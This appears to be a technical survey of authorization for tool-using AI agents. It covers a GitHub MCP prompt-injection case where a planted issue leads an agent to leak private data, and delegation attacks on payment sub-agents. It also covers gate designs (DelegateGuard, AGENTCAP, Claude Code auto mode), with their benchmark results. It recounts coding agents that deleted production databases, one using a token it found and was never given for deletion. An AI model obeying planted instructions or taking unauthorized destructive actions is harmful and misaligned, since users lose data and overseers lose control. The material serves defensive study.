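
### What the approver has to decide

In the to-do example, the useful expansion and the malicious one look much the same because both follow from text the agent found while working and both would add a tool. The solver can identify them as expansions, but it has no information about what the user wanted. It can still produce a specific call that only the new policy would allow, which is easier to judge than a page of rules.

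A stricter first policy moves more decisions to the approver. Suppose the finance manager asks the company's payment agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number is in an invoice that the agent hasn't opened. If the first policy allows payments to any account, choosing one later only narrows the policy, so nobody reviews the choice, even if a note in the invoice supplied the number. If the first policy allows no payments, adding the supplier's account expands it, so the approver has to decide whether the number is genuine. The manager may have hoped to leave that decision to the agent. Refusing all expansions would avoid the decision, but the agent then couldn't pay the bill.

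The approver can be a model instead of a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross its sandbox boundary. With this feature, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, but the guarantee again depends on a model's judgement. Experience with Claude Code's auto mode helps show how well people approve such requests.

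The choice of approver also matters. Progent assumes that the user is honest, so if a trainee with no right to pay suppliers asks for a payment, the model drafts a policy that allows it. If the trainee also answers the approval requests, the solver check offers no protection. The company would need a general rule about who may pay, or a different approver.

Progent is more effective against overreach. If the current account is short and the agent tries to move money from the reserve fund, a policy written for an electricity bill is unlikely to cover the transfer, so the agent has to ask for approval. The agent also needs approval to raise its limit, even after a hundred correct payments, though that record may make the approver more willing to agree.

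The rules check a call's tool and arguments, so they can't detect whether the company paid the same bill last week. They also allow twenty payments of 490 euros when the limit is 500 euros per payment. Three agents that review a new payee may all rely on the same outdated supplier file.

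## Passing permission to other agents and services

In a May 2025 demonstration, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs posted a bug report that got an agent to publish a user's private information (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). They set up a GitHub account with one public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. Anyone can post an "issue", such as a bug report or a suggestion, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one that contained instructions for an agent.

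The account's owner was running Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop app, connected to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. The owner asked the agent to look at the open issues on the game. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) to the game's public repository, where anyone could read it. The data included the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

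According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private repositories because the server worked through the user's own account. In the planted issue, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the attacker complained that the project's author was not well known and asked for a new chapter to fix this. The table lists the three things that determined the outcome.

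| | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| The token allowed | Any repository open to the user, including private ones | Pull requests |
| The user asked for | Open issues on one public repository | Nothing |
| The issue chose | The README file in all the author's repositories | A public chapter about the author |

The token allowed far more actions than the user had asked for, and the issue's author could choose any of those extra actions. Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code, which carried out valid calls from a logged-in user. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but many choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

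Invariant Labs suggests a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the attack when the agent first tried to read a private repository, but it would also stop the agent from copying a fix between two of the user's own projects. A token that only gave access to the Pacman repository would also have stopped the attack, but somebody would have to issue a new one for each job.

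### What a valid token settles

MCP's rules on tokens have become stricter since then. The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap targets 30 March 2027 for the next one.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user wants a board presentation from the company's file store. The assistant has no token yet, so the file store's MCP server rejects its first request and points it to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The user logs in there through a browser and approves the access. The assistant then receives a token and attaches it to every request.

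The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the assistant to specify which MCP server it wants a token for, and requires that server to reject any token issued for a different one. A malicious server that receives a token therefore can't use it to read the user's files elsewhere. If the file store needs another service, such as a search engine, it must get a separate token for that service. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to forward the token from the assistant. The July revision also requires the assistant to check which authorization server sent a reply, if the reply identifies the server. Without this check, a malicious authorization server could trick the assistant into handing over a credential from an honest one.

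These rules stop one service from reusing a token at another. They would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because the agent read the private repositories and opened the pull request through the same server, with a token that was valid there. Support for the authorization rules is also optional, and servers that run on the user's own computer are supposed to get their credentials another way.

A valid token doesn't show that a particular call serves the user's request. The user consents once, and the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. Dissanayaka writes of OAuth, the standard MCP's rules are based on: "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." Siu and colleagues consider an action secure only if the overall goal is authorized, the action serves that goal, the instruction came from an authenticated source, and the data stays with people allowed to see it. The pull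 request failed at least three of these conditions because an outsider chose it, it did nothing for the user's request, and it made private data public.

The specification leaves this judgement mainly to people. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't require it. If a call needs a permission that the token lacks, the server can reject it and name the missing permission. An agent acting for a user should then request a new token that covers both its earlier permissions and the missing one. The agent can therefore request more permissions as a job goes on, although the user or the authorization server can refuse. If a planted instruction causes the rejected call, the user sees a consent screen for a permission that only the attacker needs.

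The MCP specification uses "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy did, for an attack on an MCP server that connects to another company's service. The attacker uses a stolen authorization code to get a token without the user's consent. The GitHub agent was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since it used its own permission on files that a stranger had designated.

### A request for a summary becomes a payment

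Passing a job to another agent makes it harder to keep track of what the user wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example with invoices:

1. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out that the user allowed only reading.
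5. The sub-agent calls a payment tool, which receives a valid credential and sends the money.
6. The payment service can verify the caller but has no way to find out that an email caused the payment.

The orchestrator could trigger a payment without permission to pay by messaging an agent that had that permission. MCP's ban on forwarding tokens doesn't prevent this, because the finance sub-agent pays with its own credential. The ban requires a separate token for the next service but doesn't require that token to be narrower than the user's original grant.

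An agent may also shorten the task description at each handoff, so "Summarize these invoices, and don't change anything" can become "deal with these invoices" even when no attacker is involved. The sub-agent needs a record of the user's grant that the orchestrator cannot rewrite.

MCP doesn't yet have a standard for passing permission to other agents and services. *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026) quotes the protocol's August 2026 roadmap, which acknowledges that authorization still centres on a person clicking approval in a browser, while agents increasingly act for offline users or "delegate narrower permissions to sub-agents". The maintainers want a standard way for servers to identify such agents and decide whether to trust them.

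### The same invoices under DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a gate that keeps such a record outside the models. Each grant has the form

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

where h is the agent that holds the grant, p is its purpose, L is the set of data labels it covers, O is the set of permitted operations and S is the set of permitted destinations, or "sinks". The number d limits how many more times agents can delegate the job, and r records whether somebody has revoked the grant.

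A trusted component called the adapter turns the user's request into a root grant. An agent can then create a child grant for another agent only if the child's purpose falls within its own and

L_child ⊆ L_parent, O_child ⊆ O_parent, S_child ⊆ S_parent, d_child < d_parent

For the invoice summary, the grants might look like this.

| | Orchestrator's root grant | Finance sub-agent's grant | Grant the attacker needs |
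|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | invoices/summarize | invoices/summarize/totals | invoices/pay |
| Data labels | Invoice | Invoice | Invoice |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Read, transform, transmit | Pay |
| Destinations | User, internal notes | Internal notes | Bank |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict | Issued by the adapter | Allowed | Refused |

The orchestrator can ask the sub-agent to add up the invoices, but it cannot create a grant to pay them, because its own grant covers neither payments nor the bank. If the sub-agent tries to pay anyway, the gate checks the proposed action against the sub-agent's grant and refuses, because that grant doesn't cover payments or the bank either. Every destination in a child grant must also be in its parent's, so no chain of agents that starts from this root grant can reach the bank.

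The gate also checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it. If the user cancels the summary, a sub-agent that starts work an hour later can't use its grant. This matters when software queues jobs for agents, because a job can still be in the queue after the task that created it has ended.

The rules require only d to shrink at each step, so an orchestrator under attack can pass on all its other permissions unchanged. The rules therefore prevent permissions from growing but do not ensure that each sub-agent gets only the permissions it needs.

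Like the earlier gates, DelegateGuard can't stop a payment that bypasses it, so Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend blocking direct network connections. A sub-agent that works for several people might also hold a second grant that does allow payments. DelegateGuard checks an action against one grant, so the surrounding software has to make sure the sub-agent uses the grant that came with the job.

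### How much depends on the root grant

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows: email triage, scheduling, contract summaries, code review and customer records. They combined each workflow with three places to plant instructions and three kinds of attack, for 45 attacks in total. The attacks tried to send data to an outside address, create a wider grant or act after somebody had revoked the grant. Each attack had a matching legitimate task.

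DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. This shows only that the code enforces its rules, since every attack involved an action the rules forbid. The gate is still necessary with weak models. Of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44.

In another test, Tran-Truong and colleagues left the gate unchanged and introduced mistakes into the root grant. Adding one outside address "for convenience" let 30 of the 45 attacks through, though the gate still blocked the 15 that used revoked grants. Leaving out a necessary operation blocked every legitimate action. So a single mistake in the root grant can undo most of the protection, and nothing further down the chain can correct it. The adapter is supposed to ask the user, or apply a company rule, before it adds an outside destination.

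The next test ran whole workflows with scripted agents, arranged in three ways. The table compares DelegateGuard with four alternatives on 45 attacks and 45 legitimate tasks. A leak means secret data reached a place where the attacker could read it.

| Defence | Attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
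| Labels with allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Block every message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

A separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, in which the agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal, gave similar results. Of 45 attacks, 38 leaked data without a gate and nine did with DelegateGuard. After one refusal, the model tried again to send the data to the same outside address, and the gate refused again.

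A fixed list of destinations did as well as DelegateGuard in the table, and it is much simpler. In ten additional cases designed to show the difference between them, the fixed list allowed every message and DelegateGuard blocked every one. In five of these cases, somebody cancelled the task before the agent tried to send its message. In the other five, the agent tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. The fixed list may be enough for a company whose agents never delegate and whose tasks finish in seconds.

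### The leak that the grant permits

All of DelegateGuard's leaks in these two tests came from code review. In that workflow, an agent has information about an unpublished security flaw and is supposed to post a review comment on a public repository, so it needs permission to post where anyone can read. Code review was one of five workflows, which is why the leak rate was exactly 20%. A benchmark with more public destinations would have produced a higher rate. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added three more workflows with public destinations, 36 of 84 attacks (43%) leaked data.

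A gate cannot prevent all leaks of secret content if its decision depends on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not on the content or volume of the message. Proposition 1 proves that if such a gate permits a destination that outsiders can read, there is a way to send secret content there that the gate will allow.

The proof takes a legitimate action that the gate permits, such as posting the comment "please rename this variable". Now replace the text with a description of the security flaw and keep everything else the same. Write M for the gate's decision, c for the chain of grants, and x and x′ for the two texts. Since M ignores the text,

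M(h, p, o, L, s, c, x) = M(h, p, o, L, s, c, x′)

The gate permitted x, so it also permits x′, and anyone who reads the comment learns about the flaw.

The argument follows almost directly from the definition of the gate, but it rules out a class of fixes. Shorter delegation chains, narrower purposes and stronger signatures cannot help, because the leaking comment satisfies them as well as the harmless one does. This is the clearest result on harm within permission, since the agent stays within a valid grant and the harm lies in the text it posts.

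The proof assumes that both texts have the same labels L. If software outside the model labels every message reliably, and the grant doesn't cover the label on the secret, the gate can refuse x′. In DelegateGuard's design, the connectors that supply data also attach the labels, and agents can't remove them. But the attack tests let an agent declare the labels on its own message, so it could leave one out. Even with perfect labels, the result applies to code review, where the agent can't write a useful comment unless the grant covers information about the flaw.

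If the user in the GitHub case had asked the agent to fix the issues on the Pacman game as well as read them, opening a public pull request would have been a legitimate part of the job, and a list of allowed destinations would have let the leak through. A grant that covered only data labelled as public could still have blocked the leak, as long as the private data kept its label when the model rewrote it.

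A gate can avoid the conclusion of Proposition 1 by inspecting the content. After Invariant Labs' demonstration, GitHub (2025) added a check that looks for passwords and similar secrets in MCP calls involving public repositories. It would probably have missed the owner's salary, which doesn't look like a password. The strictest check in DelegateGuard's tests blocked every message containing the secret, which prevented all the leaks but broke four of the five workflows. Those four were supposed to deliver that information to the user or to an internal record.

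Changing the destination is another option. When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated every permitted destination as internal, DelegateGuard's leaks fell to zero. For instance, a company could have its agent write review comments as private drafts for a person to publish, though that person would then have to notice any secret in them.

### AGENTCAP's signed chain

AGENTCAP, a system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, uses signed tokens for individual tool calls. An agent can pass permission to another agent in the same session by signing a new token for the same action on the same resource. The new token's lifetime and budget (the number of calls it allows) can't exceed those of the old one, and it must allow fewer further delegations. Before a call runs, the gate checks every signature back to the original token.

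In the invoice example, an orchestrator with a token for reading the inbox can pass on only permission to read it. The finance sub-agent could still request a payment token directly from AGENTCAP's policy engine, which follows one policy for the whole application rather than a separate grant for each task. The sub-agent must declare an intent, such as paying a bill, but the model writes that declaration and could do so under an attacker's influence.

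AGENTCAP checks where argument values came from, so it stops the payment if the account appears only in the attacker's email. If the user's request also mentioned the account, for example by asking for a summary of that supplier's invoices, the check could accept it. DelegateGuard's root grant would block the payment in both cases, because the user asked only for a summary. On the other hand, AGENTCAP binds each token to a session, so the sub-agent can't use a token it received for someone else's job.

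AGENTCAP also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default. A refused call multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal one closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. In the sample banking policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to get a payment token. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal calls to qualify again. This limits an agent that keeps probing for weaknesses. It could also let an attacker stop a company's payments with a single planted instruction, if the agent tries to follow it and the gate refuses.

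Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with it | User's task completed under attack, without | User's task completed under attack, with |
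|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

With no attacks, AGENTCAP lowered the task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o were meant only to make the agent give the user a particular answer, which involves no tool call for the gate to check. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

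On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP but completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack. The comparison favours AGENTCAP, because its developers wrote the policies in advance from descriptions of the tools and the benchmark's tasks, while Progent's model wrote its own during each task. AGENTCAP's developers fixed their policies before running the tests, though, and included no rules aimed at particular attack texts. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

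Neither benchmark has agents delegating to one another, so the figures in the table are evidence only for the checks on individual calls. The evidence for the chain of signed tokens comes from small scenarios that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built themselves, in which AGENTCAP refused all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or use it in an unrelated session.

### When the sub-agent is supposed to pay

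Suppose the finance manager asks the company's payment agent to pay the electricity bill, and the agent delegates the payment to a finance sub-agent. The root grant in DelegateGuard has to include both the payment action and the supplier's account. The adapter should take the account from a trusted supplier file, not from the invoice.

With that grant, the sub-agent cannot move money out of the reserve fund or pay a different supplier. A hundred correct payments don't widen the grant, because only the adapter can issue a new one. AGENTCAP's trust score rises with good behaviour, but it can unlock only permissions already in the policy.

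The two systems differ if a trainee with no right to pay suppliers makes the request. DelegateGuard starts from what the requesting user may authorize, so a correct adapter would issue no grant for the payment. An AGENTCAP token identifies the agent but not the person who made the request, so the company would need a separate policy for trainees, as it would with ScopeGate.

Both systems let the sub-agent pay a bill again after the company settled it last week, and neither would detect that three reviewing agents had confirmed the supplier's account from the same outdated file. DelegateGuard also doesn't limit the number of payments, so if it allows one payment of 490 euros, it also allows twenty payments of that size. An AGENTCAP token can be limited to a single payment, but the conditions for issuing a token don't consider how many the agent has already used. To protect the money for wages,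 the gate would have to keep a running total of payments across all the agents that can make them.

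## A deleted production database: valid access and a wrong belief

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's credential was valid, and there was no attacker. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Later retellings are less reliable. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an Amazon Web Services key, but Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token.

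### From a staging task to the production database

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, where developers try out changes before they reach production, the system that customers use. According to Crane, the incident went as follows:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
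3. It went looking for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a volumeDelete request with the token and the volume's ID.
5. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The production database was on it.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Crane had no idea that it could also delete volumes.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation on the subject. This reply is weak evidence, since a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what produced the action. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted was about git, a program for tracking changes to code, and didn't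 mention storage.

Crane posted that three months of data were gone, which turned out to be wrong. The request had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also kept copies elsewhere. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. By then, rental firms had spent Saturday serving customers whose bookings they couldn't see.

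### A similar mistake in July

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly wiped the production database of a developer's personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) summarizes the case, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives more detail. Both rely on what the developer wrote on Reddit.

The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix problems with the schema, the definition of the database's tables. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma. This command can use a "shadow database", a disposable database in which Prisma replays the project's earlier schema changes. The agent gave the production database's address for the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and started rebuilding them from an outdated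 set of changes. Two tables were missing from that set, so they disappeared. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Writing for Prisma, Madden (2026) confirms in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and mentions a late-July incident that matches this one. Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. It's also possible that the agent knew it was using the production database but didn't know that Prisma would empty it, which would also be a wrong belief.

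Prisma already had a safeguard for agents. It prompts for explicit permission when it detects an AI agent running `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes a database, according to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*. In July the agent wiped a database with a different command, whose name suggests a harmless comparison.

### Wrong about the volume, and not allowed to delete it

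The PocketOS agent made two separate errors. It was wrong about which environment the volume belonged to, and it took a step nobody had authorized, using a key nobody had given it for that purpose.

If the agent had guessed right and the volume had held only staging data, the deletion might have done little harm, but it would still have been overreach. If Crane had instead asked the agent to delete the staging volume and supplied a token for the job, the agent would not have overreached, but it could still have destroyed the production database by picking the wrong volume.

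| | PocketOS, April | Personal website, July |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent took to be true | The deletion would affect only staging | The production database could serve as the shadow database |
| What its credential allowed | Everything in the Railway account | Changes to the production database |
| What a person had authorized | A routine task in staging | Repairs to the production database |
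| Failures | Wrong belief and overreach | Mainly wrong belief |

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) similarly distinguishes verification gaps from authority gaps. In a verification gap, an agent can't confirm a fact that its next step depends on, so it should run one limited check and hand the job to someone else if that fails. In an authority gap, nobody has clearly approved a high-impact step. A lookup can't close this gap, so the agent should describe the consequences and ask.

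Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents act without checking partly because developers reward it. For example, the database tests in AgentBench, a well-known benchmark, compare the final state of a database with the correct one. An agent that guesses a record's ID and happens to be right scores the same as one that checked. This could explain why agents guess, but there's no direct evidence that it caused either incident.

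### Why finding a key was enough

The PocketOS token was a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Railway's software checked the token and the request, as it would have for a deployment script. It had no information about how the agent got the token, what PocketOS had created it for or what task the agent was doing. In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, Railway's rule amounted to "Token controls delete", with no premise about the agent or its task.

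With such keys, permission to read a file can include permission to do whatever the keys in that file allow. Let G be the permissions that someone deliberately gave the agent, K the set of working keys it can find, and perm(k) what key k allows. The agent can then do anything in

G ∪ ⋃ perm(k), taken over all k in K

At PocketOS, G covered work in staging, but a single key gave the agent access to the whole Railway account. K can also grow during a job, because one key may open a system that contains more keys. A company that reviews only G can badly underestimate what its agent can do.

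Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that developers could limit a project token to one environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

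The narrower tokens might not have helped. A token for staging alone would have stopped the deletion. But PocketOS needed this one to manage domains, probably including those of its production services, and a project token for production could presumably have deleted the production volume too. The token that fitted the job was one that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab's list doesn't include one. (Railway's login system for third-party apps does have more detailed permissions.)

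In the July case, a read-only credential would have prevented the wipe, but also the schema repairs the developer wanted. A credential for a separate test database would have been better. The agent could have prepared the repairs there for the developer to apply to production.

Another approach is to keep keys where agents can't find them. Users of Railway's MCP server log in through a browser and choose which projects an agent can reach. The server then issues short-lived tokens that aren't stored in a file. This protects only users who have also removed their old tokens. AGENTCAP's tokens are harder to misuse because each works only for one agent and session. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that can block an agent's search for credentials.

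Railway also made mistakes easier to reverse. Its dashboard already delayed the deletion of a volume for 48 hours, and Railway extended that delay to requests from programs (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). This would have let PocketOS undo the deletion, even though the agent would still have been wrong. It wouldn't help in a case like the one in July, where the agent emptied the tables and left the storage volume in place.

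### Execute, deny or halt

Both agents acted without knowing something important. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, describes a gate that stops an action when it lacks the facts to judge it. Let D(a) be the set of facts needed to judge action a. Each fact d has an uncertainty U(d) between 0 and 1, and the gate treats it as known only if U(d) is no higher than a threshold θ. The facts must also be consistent and must not depend on anything still unresolved. The gate has three possible outcomes:

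- *execute*, if it has the facts and they permit the action;
- *deny*, if it has the facts and they rule the action out;
- *halt*, if it doesn't have the facts.

In Fernandez's example, an agent tries to make a payment. The gate needs the account's status, the transaction limit and a risk indicator, and θ is 0.2. If the account is active, the payment is within the limit and the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1, the payment goes ahead. If the payment exceeds the limit, the gate denies it. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.35, the gate halts.

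Denial and halting both block the action, so a gate that denied every doubtful request would be just as safe. A denial is final, but after a halt the system looks for the missing fact and the gate checks the request again. If nobody can supply the fact, the action never runs. At PocketOS, the gate could have halted the deletion while the system queried Railway for the environments that used the volume. Once the result showed that production used it, the gate would have denied the request.

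The weak point is the uncertainty estimate, U(d). The PocketOS agent apparently treated its guess as a fact, so its own estimate might have been low enough to pass. The estimate has to come from outside the agent. Even then, the threshold makes confidence a reason to permit an action, which creates other problems.

### When the environment is unknown

*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* needs no threshold, because its gate tries every possible value of the unknown facts. If s is the current record, C(s) the complete sets of facts compatible with it and π the policy, the gate works out

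Act(s) = {π(c) : c ∈ C(s)}

and proceeds only if this set has exactly one member.

Suppose a company's policy lets an agent delete staging volumes but not production ones, and lets it look up any volume's name and settings. The agent proposes an action on a volume whose environment is unknown.

| Proposed action | If staging | If production | Act(s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume | Allow | Refuse | {allow, refuse} | Halt |
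| Look up its settings | Allow | Allow | {allow} | Allow |

The gate halts the deletion because whether it is allowed depends on the environment. It allows the lookup because that is permitted in either environment. The lookup may then reveal the environment, so the gate can allow or refuse the deletion. If the company banned agents from deleting any volume, the gate could refuse immediately, since the environment wouldn't change the answer. No safe gate could allow more with the same information, because when the right answer depends on the environment, any fixed answer is wrong in one of the possible environments.

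The list of possibilities has to be complete. If it contains only "staging" and "production", it has no correct value for a volume that both environments use. Somebody might then record such a volume as "staging", and the gate would allow the deletion.

The gate also has to classify each action by what it does. The July command looked like a read, and a gate that classified it as one would have let it run. Ordinary reads can be risky too. The PocketOS agent got its token by reading a file, so a policy that allows every read exposes any keys in files the agent can read.

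Half of the 48 synthetic test cases lacked information needed for the decision. Without the gate, marking facts as unknown didn't help, and the system still answered all 24 cases it should not have answered. With the gate, it handled all 48 correctly. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the gate and the answer key both follow from the same policy.

The gate's caution also leaves some clear cases undecided. In another test, three models read reports of software vulnerabilities, and the system marked a fact as conflicting whenever the models disagreed. The gate never acted when it should have stopped, but it reached a decision in only 17 of the 24 cases that had a clear answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their own form of structured pausing on 144 scenarios with seven families of models. It blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, so about one in ten still got through, and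 it scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorized actions.

Prisma 8 checks one such fact in the tool itself. Each database records its schema version, and each migration (a planned schema change) specifies the version it starts from. If the two versions don't match, the migration doesn't run. Prisma 8 also has no shadow database, so nobody can repeat the July mistake with it. But the version check can't distinguish staging from production when both have the same version. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that holds the production keys from connecting to the database directly.

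### Mistaking the visible documents for all of them

Restricting what an agent can see creates a different problem. An agent with access only to staging might find no service there that uses a volume and wrongly conclude that nobody needs the volume, even though the access controls are working correctly.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) measures this error with 72 tasks on business acquisitions, compliance audits and security incidents. Each task has six synthetic documents, and in most tasks the agent can't access an important one. In one task, the agent must recommend whether an acquisition should go ahead. The documents it can read support proceeding with caution. A restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability that should block the deal. The agent can't read the annex, but one of the visible documents mentions that it leaves out restricted internal material. The correct response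 is to withhold the recommendation and report what is missing.

The main measure is the unsafe completeness rate. Among tasks with important evidence missing, it is the share in which the response looks complete and doesn't correctly report the gap. A scripted baseline that silently ignored missing documents scored 100% in all three subject areas, and one that reported the gap and stopped when necessary scored 0%. These scores follow from how Tallam wrote the scripts. The results for language models on the acquisition tasks are more informative:

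| Model | Unsafe completeness rate | Average answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0% | 0.677 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 0.469 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.417 |
| Claude Haiku | 28.6% | 0.488 |

Haiku presented an incomplete answer as complete in 6 of 21 cases. It never did so in the compliance audits or the security incidents, but in the security incidents it was too cautious, withholding an answer in 21.4% of the cases where the rules allowed a partial one. So an agent's caution in one kind of work is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Llama had a perfect safety score but gave the worst answers.

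These models are mostly small or old by late 2026 standards, and Tallam ran them through different software, so small differences between them mean little. The task is also easier than many real ones, since the agent can read in a document that something is missing. The PocketOS agent had no similar warning that its view of the volume was incomplete.

### When the payment agent can't reach the ledger

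Suppose the company's payment agent receives an electricity bill while the ledger is offline. A gate that halts on unknown facts blocks payment until the ledger is back. If the ledger then wrongly lists the bill as unpaid, the gate allows a second payment. An outdated supplier file is just as dangerous when three reviewing agents have all consulted it, because their agreement may lead the gate to treat a false account number as known.

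If the policy doesn't check who made the request, the gate won't stop a trainee who has no right to pay suppliers. A note in an invoice can change the account number unless the gate treats account numbers from invoices as unknown until a trusted source confirms them. A hundred correct payments don't expand what the policy allows. Twenty payments of 490 euros will all pass unless the policy also checks the running total and the balance needed for wages.

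The gate can also refuse to move money out of the reserve fund, as long as the request goes through it. If the agent finds a banking key in an old file and sends the transfer directly to the bank, the gate can't block it.

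## Claude Code's auto mode: a model that judges whether the user consented

Several of these designs leave the hardest decisions to a person, as Progent does when an update would widen the agent's policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user constantly for permission to run commands or change files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

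In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The classifier has to spot dangerous commands and, because users sometimes want such commands run, determine from the conversation whether the user consented to each one. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode.

### Which actions reach the classifier

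Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies usually settles the matter:

1. Users and administrators can write permission rules. A "deny" rule blocks a matching call, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule lets the call run.
2. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception.
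3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

The first two steps involve no model. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier. Edits inside the project run freely because developers can review them through version control.

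The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to lean toward blocking. If it clears a call, the call runs without going to the second stage. If it flags a call, the second stage receives the same input and reasons about it before deciding whether to release the call.

The model's rules are written in ordinary English. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "hard deny" rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says. "Soft deny" rules cover actions like force-pushing (overwriting the history of a shared code repository), and the user can override them with an explicit request such as "force-push this branch". A general request like "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push.

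Users can also tighten the limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides the reason for it no longer applies. But the ban exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, which can't happen to a "deny" rule.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

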